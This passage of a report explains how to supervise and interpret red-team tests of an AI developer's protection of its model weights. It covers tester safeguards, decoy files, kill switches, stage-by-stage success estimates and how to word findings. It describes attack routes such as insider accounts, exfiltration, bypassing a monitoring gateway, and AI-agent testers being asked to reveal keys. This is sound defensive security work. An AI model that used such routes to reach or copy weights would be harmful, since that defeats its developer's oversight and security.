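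If the testers use AI agents, the software around each agent should add the key to the agent's requests without showing it to the agent. An attacker then can't get the key just by asking the agent for it.

Expiry dates don't work for passwords that the testers steal from employees, because a sudden reset could give the test away. The testers should report each stolen password to the control team the same day, so that the control team can change them all at the end, or sooner if one gives access to the real weights.

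Once the testers are near the real weights, two people should have to approve each further step, as TIBER-EU requires for leg-ups. One could be the control team's leader and the other the engineer responsible for the weights, if that engineer already knows about the test. The storage system can enforce this rule for accounts the control team created. If the testers have taken over a real administrator's account, the rule depends entirely on their honesty and on someone watching them.

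Testers can prove they had access without copying anything valuable. CISA's testers sent the organisers screenshots showing full control of several sensitive systems. Screenshots are easy to fake and may contain secrets, so a developer could instead put a small file containing a random code beside the weights, under the same permissions. A tester who returns the code could have read the weights too. To test whether they could also copy the weights out, testers can use a decoy file.

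The control team shouldn't rely on the testers' log, since a tester who stole the weights would leave that out. The team can require testers to connect through a gateway it runs, which records their traffic where they can't edit it. Each week someone compares the two records and asks about any differences. A tester could still get around the gateway by sending data directly from a machine inside the company, so the comparison should include the cluster's records of outgoing traffic.

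An AI developer could assign a few engineers who know about the test to watch only the real weights, much as a nuclear plant's regular guards stay on duty during a mock attack. The engineers could close off access at once but, like those guards, would not be allowed to help the defenders or the testers. If the organisers told the defenders to stop blocking the red team, the organisers would list the accounts and machines affected, set an end date, and keep everything else under normal protection.

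### After the attack

The ECB wants testers to clean up after a test by shutting down the connections they used to control machines, removing their back doors, and changing or deleting the passwords and keys they obtained. It also asks for a procedure for restoring backups, because a backup made during the test may contain the testers' programs, and restoring a server from it months later could reinstall a back door.

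The ECB also lists date and scope "kill switches", which presumably stop a program after a set day or outside the agreed systems. Losing track of a program, as happened in the CISA test, is much less worrying if it switches itself off on a fixed date. The testers put programs on administrators' workstations, hoping someone would connect one of the machines to a more sensitive network. Several weeks later they lost contact with the machines, and the organisers didn't tell them why. CISA thinks the machines either stayed where they were or could no longer call out, but it couldn't be sure.

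After a test near model weights, the developer should close every connection and change every password on the first day after the attack ends, and keep copies of the testers' programs on an isolated machine for the review. This departs from the ECB's advice, which is ideally to delay the clean-up until testers and defenders have gone through the attack together, perhaps ten weeks later. At the same 1 percent a week, a login left open that long has almost a 10 percent chance of being stolen.

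The testers also have to list anything that might still be on the company's systems, with file names, locations and fingerprints. The ECB points out that leftovers can confuse later investigations. The organisation with the forgotten web shell had this problem, since its staff could only guess where it came from. Someone outside the red team should then look for each item on the list and retry each of the testers' routes.

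The test report needs protection for as long as the weaknesses it describes remain. The European Central Bank requires a register of every copy and who received it, and tells testers to leave out the client's name. The test manager can read the full report at the client's premises or ask for a version without sensitive details. An AI developer could give an outside assessor the same choice. It could also store the description of each weakness separately from the names of the affected machines, so that a thief would have to steal both. The testers should destroy their copies, but they will still remember the best way into the system.

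### What the safeguards do to the result

Most of these safeguards make the attack harder than it would be for a thief:

| Safeguard | What becomes less realistic | How to reduce the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Testers work on company computers | They can't use their own equipment | Let them install their own tools on isolated machines |
| Access that expires | A thief's access might not lapse | Renew it automatically while testers need it |
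| Two approvals | Testers have to wait | Approve likely steps in advance |
| Proof without copying | The test omits the last stage of the theft | Copy a decoy |
| Traffic through one gateway | Defenders may recognise the address | Use several outgoing addresses |
| Engineers watching the real weights | More people know about the test | Choose people who don't work with the defenders |
| Kill switches | The testers' programs can't spread or last as a thief's might | Test this on a replica |

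Waiting for approval may matter most. Ten approvals that take six hours each use up only two and a half days of a 12-week test, but staff at the water utility that CISA tested cut off infected computers within 2 to 20 minutes. If the testers there had needed half an hour to get permission for their next step, they would have lost access to each computer before permission came. Organisers should therefore decide in advance what testers may do in the first hour on a new machine, and require the two approvals only for steps that would let them read, decrypt or share the real weights.

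### Whether to test near the most valuable weights

A developer could reasonably keep testers away from its best model. The theft of one file could not be undone, and the attack on FireEye shows that a state may find it worthwhile to break into the testers' systems. A replica or a decoy can provide much of the same evidence at far less risk.

The opposing argument is that thieves won't stay away. CISA's red teams took over two organisations' networks in the tests published in August 2026, and one organisation didn't know until CISA told it afterwards, as Paganini reports. The forgotten web shell supports both sides of the argument, because earlier security testing had probably left it there and a later test found it. Defenders in the same organisation had already reported a serious flaw in that server, but CISA found that their leaders had given the repair a low priority. Sometimes such a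 flaw gets fixed only after a test shows what an intruder could do.

With invented numbers, suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights over the next three years:

| Choice | Risk removed by fixing what the test finds | Risk added by the test | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Test with access to the real weights | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
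| Test on the same servers with a decoy | 2.4 points | 0.1 points | 2.3 points |

Either test is better than none, but the decoy test is clearly better. Giving testers access to the real weights would be worthwhile only if safeguards could reduce the added risk to below 0.7 points. Nobody can measure these risks precisely, so the decision depends mostly on how much a decoy would miss. A decoy with the same protection as the real file will miss little except mistakes in the real file's own permissions, which an engineer can look for without giving the testers access.

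The reasons for keeping testers away from the real file therefore don't justify keeping them off the servers that hold it. If those servers are too fragile or too poorly monitored for a supervised test, the developer should fix that before storing its best model there.

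## Reading the result: recording artificialities and adjusting the verdict

Even a well-run test with a decoy on the right servers leaves out parts of a real theft, so an assessor has to judge how much the company can fairly claim from the result. Assessors have no agreed way to do this for AI developers. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, no general standards yet exist for testing AI labs' defenses against the most capable states, and tests that restrict the attackers can give a lab a false sense of security.

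In a hypothetical test, an AI developer hires a red team for 12 weeks to try to copy a 2-terabyte decoy weight file to a server outside the company. The testers fail to break in for four weeks, so the control team gives them a contractor's account. Five weeks later they open the decoy. The rules let them send out only 20 gigabytes, 1 percent of the file, and the control team assumes that the rest would follow. After another week, the defenders notice an unusual login and announce that they would halt the training run. The company's managers want to report that the defenders stopped the attack, while the testers want to report that they stole the model.

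### One row for each artificiality

The assessor can start with a register that has one row for each artificiality:

| Rule | Reason | Defence affected | Direction of distortion | Substitute evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks on the cluster's management software | A fault could halt training | Limits on administrators' powers | Defences look better | Testers failed to take over a scaled-down replica | Whether the live system has mistakes that the replica lacks |
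| Contractor's account supplied after four weeks | Limited time | Barriers to outsiders | Defences look worse | A log of four weeks of failed attempts | How long a patient thief would need to get in |
| Only 1 percent of the file sent out, the rest assumed | A large transfer could slow the network | Limits and alarms on outgoing data | Defences look worse if those limits work | 20 gigabytes left without setting off an alarm | Whether the other 99 percent would get out |
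| Defenders announce a halt without ordering it | Idle chips are expensive | The halt system and the decision to use it | Defences look better | Staff halted a small job in under a minute | Whether anyone would stop the main run |

Planners should fill in the first four columns before the attack, while nobody knows which direction will favour their side. Thompson (1982), in *Did We Learn Anything From That Exercise?*, a critique of how the US Navy analysed its exercises, warns that analysts in a hurry may look only for evidence that confirms what they already think. During the test, the control team adds a row for anything unplanned, such as a long pause or a player who exploits a rule. Thompson describes ships that sail along the edge of the exercise area because their opponents may not attack from outside it.

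European banks already collect much of this information. The ECB requires the red team's report to list leg-ups, departures from the plan and flags that the testers missed. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025) also calls for the reasons for leaving anything out and the steps the firm took to manage risk. Neither document calls for a record of which side each limit favoured, the information an assessor needs most.

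Two rows in the example make the defences look better and two make them look worse, but they don't cancel out, because they affect different defences and nobody knows how large any of the effects are. Thompson discusses the same problem in an exercise where ships successfully engage 70 percent of incoming aircraft. "Destroyed" aircraft still clutter the radar, which makes the defenders' job harder than in a real battle. But the ships seldom fire more than two missiles at a target, so their supplies last unrealistically long. Thompson knew of no accurate way to adjust the 70 percent for these effects and recommended judging each artificiality separately.

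The ECB asks testers to describe the real impact of each weakness "if there were no limitations of a test". This is reasonable if someone can check the claim, for instance by having an engineer confirm that the decoy and the real weights have the same permissions. Any figure for a thief's chance of getting the real file out would still be a guess, and the report should label it as one.

### Multiplying the stages

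A theft succeeds only if every stage does, so the chance of the whole attack is

chance of getting in × chance of then reaching storage × chance of then copying the file out

If the three stages of an attack have success rates of 30, 50 and 40 percent, the whole attack succeeds 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 6 percent of the time. A single live test can't supply these rates because it shows only whether each stage worked that time. They have to come from repeated runs on a replica, a series of earlier tests or experts' estimates.

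In the invented test, the control team assumed most of the copying, so little evidence supports the 40 percent figure. If the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 100 percent, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is between 0.15 × 0.10 and 0.15 × 1.00, or 1.5 to 15 percent. The report should give that range instead of 6 percent.

Measuring the last stage only a few times leaves a wide range for the whole attack. If testers got the file out in 4 of 10 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent, and the whole attack's chance of success would still range from about 2 to 11 percent. With 40 successes in 100 runs, that range would narrow to about 4.5 to 7.5 percent. AI agents could do that many runs on a replica, but the last stage would then be only as realistic as the replica. These ranges are also calculated as if the success rates of the first two stages were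 known exactly. If the chance of getting in could be anywhere from 15 to 50 percent, of reaching storage from 30 to 70 percent, and of copying the file from 10 to 100 percent, the chance of completing all three ranges from 0.45 to 35 percent. That range is too wide to be useful, so it is better to report the stages separately.

The stages also affect one another. The CISA team that tested a large organisation in 2022 stole a secret early on that let it forge login tickets. It used forged tickets for the rest of the test, which made many later steps easier. In the example, the 40 percent might come from testers who started with an ordinary researcher's account. An intruder who got in by stealing an administrator's password might be able to switch off the limits on outgoing data and copy the file 90 percent of the time. The whole attack would then succeed 13.5 percent of the time, more than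 twice the original estimate. The original estimate can also be too high. If breaking in usually alerts the defenders, and they then let only 10 percent of transfers through, the figure falls to 1.5 percent.

The multiplication is correct only if each percentage describes attackers who have completed the earlier stages in a realistic way. Testers who start at the storage server should therefore have the access a real intruder would have on arrival, and the defenders should have seen any alarms the intruder would have set off on the way.

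### What three failed attacks can rule out

A company that has held three exercises without a successful attack may feel fairly safe. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, derives the limit on what it can claim. If an attack has a chance *p* of succeeding in each exercise, the chance that it fails in all *n* exercises is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is compatible with the failures at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

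(1 − *p*)³ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%

Three exercises without a successful attack are therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to 63 percent. The rate may be far lower, but even an attack that works one time in five would fail three times in a row about half the time.

A common shortcut sets the limit at 3/*n*. Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that it is very accurate when *n* is large. For three exercises it gives 100 percent, which rules out nothing, so assessors should use the exact formula.

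Getting the limit below 10 percent takes 29 exercises in a row without a successful attack. At one test every three years, the usual interval for European banks, that would take more than 80 years.

The formula also assumes that the attackers had the same chance in every exercise. Repairing faults after each exercise probably lowers that chance, and later doubling the size of the cluster may raise it. The 63 percent applies only to attacks under the rules of those exercises. If all three put the management software off limits, they provide no upper limit on the chance of success for a thief who goes through it. A thief with more than 12 weeks would have a better chance on any route.

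### Why a successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes an asymmetry in computer security: "things can be declared insecure by observation, but not the reverse". One break-in proves that a way in exists, but a failed attempt shows only that those testers didn't get in by the routes they tried.

Limits that favour the defender strengthen the asymmetry. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed tests of American weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Another couldn't attack a contractor's corporate network, although the weapon depended on it. Testers still found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the systems, mostly with fairly simple tools. In one case, two testers got into a weapon system within an hour and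 had full control within a day. The time limits don't weaken these findings, because more time would only have helped the testers. GAO concluded that the Department of Defense probably knew about only a small part of its weapons' vulnerabilities.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Before a test, an assessor thinks a company is equally likely to be weak or strong. The last two columns show how likely it is to be weak once the result is in:

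| Type of test | Testers succeed against a weak company | Testers succeed against a strong company | Chance it is weak after a success | Chance it is weak after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits favour the defender | 40% | 2% | 95% | 38% |
| Testers get an oversized leg-up | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

In the first test, a success is almost conclusive evidence that the company's security is weak, while a failure only lowers the assessor's estimated probability of weak security from 50 to 38 percent. In the second, the testers often win even against a strong company, so a success tells the assessor little and a failure is more informative.

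Oversized leg-ups are thus the main exception to the asymmetry, and people disagree about which leg-ups are oversized. Some weapons programme officials told GAO that the tests were unrealistic because testers had more information and access than an enemy would. The test organisations and National Security Agency officials replied that the extra help made up for testers having less time and money than real enemies. This argument is convincing when testers are given a design document, but much weaker when they are given a password that only three people hold.

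A success also means less if the organisers held back the defenders. In CISA's test of the organisation with the forgotten web shell, the testers reached some sensitive systems while the defenders were still trying to block them, and that part of the result remains valid. Anything they reached after the organisers told the defenders to stop blocking them is poor evidence about the defenders' response, though it can still reveal weak passwords and badly separated networks.

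Errors by the people running an exercise can make either result unreliable. NRC's *Analysis of Indeterminate Exercise Outcomes* lists 34 nuclear exercises from 2006 to 2018 whose outcome inspectors couldn't determine. The most common causes were poor control of the exercise and long pauses. In the only such case in 2014, a guard who helped stop the attackers was in a position that the company had planned and practised but left out of its written strategy. An assessor of a test of model weight protection should therefore read the control team's log before the testers' report, and look for late leg-ups, long pauses and warnings to the defenders.

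A failed attack is still useful if the report explains why it failed. The *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Format* (2026), from the Dutch central bank (DNB), has space to list strong controls that the testers couldn't get around. If a security key stopped the testers on six different routes, the company has good evidence that the key works. It doesn't have the same evidence if the testers ran out of time or nobody knows why they failed. In the 2022 test, CISA's team tried some likely passwords on one sensitive system and failed "for unknown reasons", which may only mean that the passwords were wrong.

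### When to void a test, repeat part of it or report a range

The NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025) offers a useful rule for exercises without a clear outcome. If inspectors gathered no usable observations, the NRC runs a new exercise. If they gathered some but saw several problems with the guards or a significant one with the controllers, they may watch an exercise that the company runs. If the problems were isolated, they may just review the company's corrections.

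For a weight test, the assessor should void the verdict if a fault affected every stage, for instance if the defenders had the test plan from the first day or nobody kept a reliable log. The company should still repair any weaknesses the testers found, such as an old server with a guessable password, because they are dangerous even if the test was flawed.

If the fault affected only one stage, it takes less work to repeat just that stage. In the invented test, the control team could restore the testers' week-nine access and let them send out the whole decoy, which would take about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second. They should do this before the debriefing, because afterwards the defenders will know which file to watch. Short trials are a poor substitute. In 2022, CISA's team sent 1 gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the organisation it was testing, and the defenders reported no reaction.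 That exposed a gap in monitoring, but the decoy is 2,000 times as large, and defenders who miss a small transfer might still notice a large one.

A range is the right answer when nobody can test the stage or when the missing evidence wouldn't change a decision. If the company's board would accept any risk below 20 percent, a range of 1.5 to 15 percent is good enough. If the board's limit is 5 percent, whether the risk is acceptable depends on the copying stage, and the company should pay for the 23 days.

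The assessor should decide what would justify a repeat before the test starts, and should report every attempt. Otherwise the company could call each defeat a flawed test and try again. If the attack works half the time, the company has an 88 percent chance of stopping it at least once in three tries.

### How to word the finding

A finding should cover where the testers started, what they did, how long it took, when anyone noticed and what nobody tested. For the invented test, it might read:

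> In a 12-week test that ended in November 2026, testers tried for four weeks to break in from outside and failed. The company then gave them a contractor's account, and within five weeks they used it and public tools to open a decoy weight file. The defenders noticed them a week later. An engineer confirmed that the same route led to the real weights. The test did not cover attacks on the cluster's management software, a full-size transfer or a real halt of the training run.

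This gives the company a clear reason to fix the route from the contractor's account to the weights. It supports neither the managers, whose defenders only announced a halt, nor the testers, who sent out only 1 percent of a file.

The mention of public tools follows another ECB requirement, that testers report how skilled an attacker would have needed to be. This is required because a red team that imitates a foreign state may succeed with methods available to an ordinary criminal. The attacker's starting point matters just as much. In one test that GAO reviewed, a weapon satisfactorily kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people with physical access. An overall grade alone would have hidden that failure, which was the more important half of the finding.

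Assessors should avoid the verdicts "secure", "passed" and "the weights could not be stolen". Thompson advises readers to treat sweeping conclusions from an exercise as a warning sign. The ECB calls its tests "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments", and a bank's certificate must list any critical functions that were in scope but not tested. An AI developer that publishes a similar certificate should include such a list.

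A promise to repair a weakness shouldn't soften the finding. Before one of the weapons tests that GAO reviewed, the programme had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities identified in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same weaknesses to take control again.
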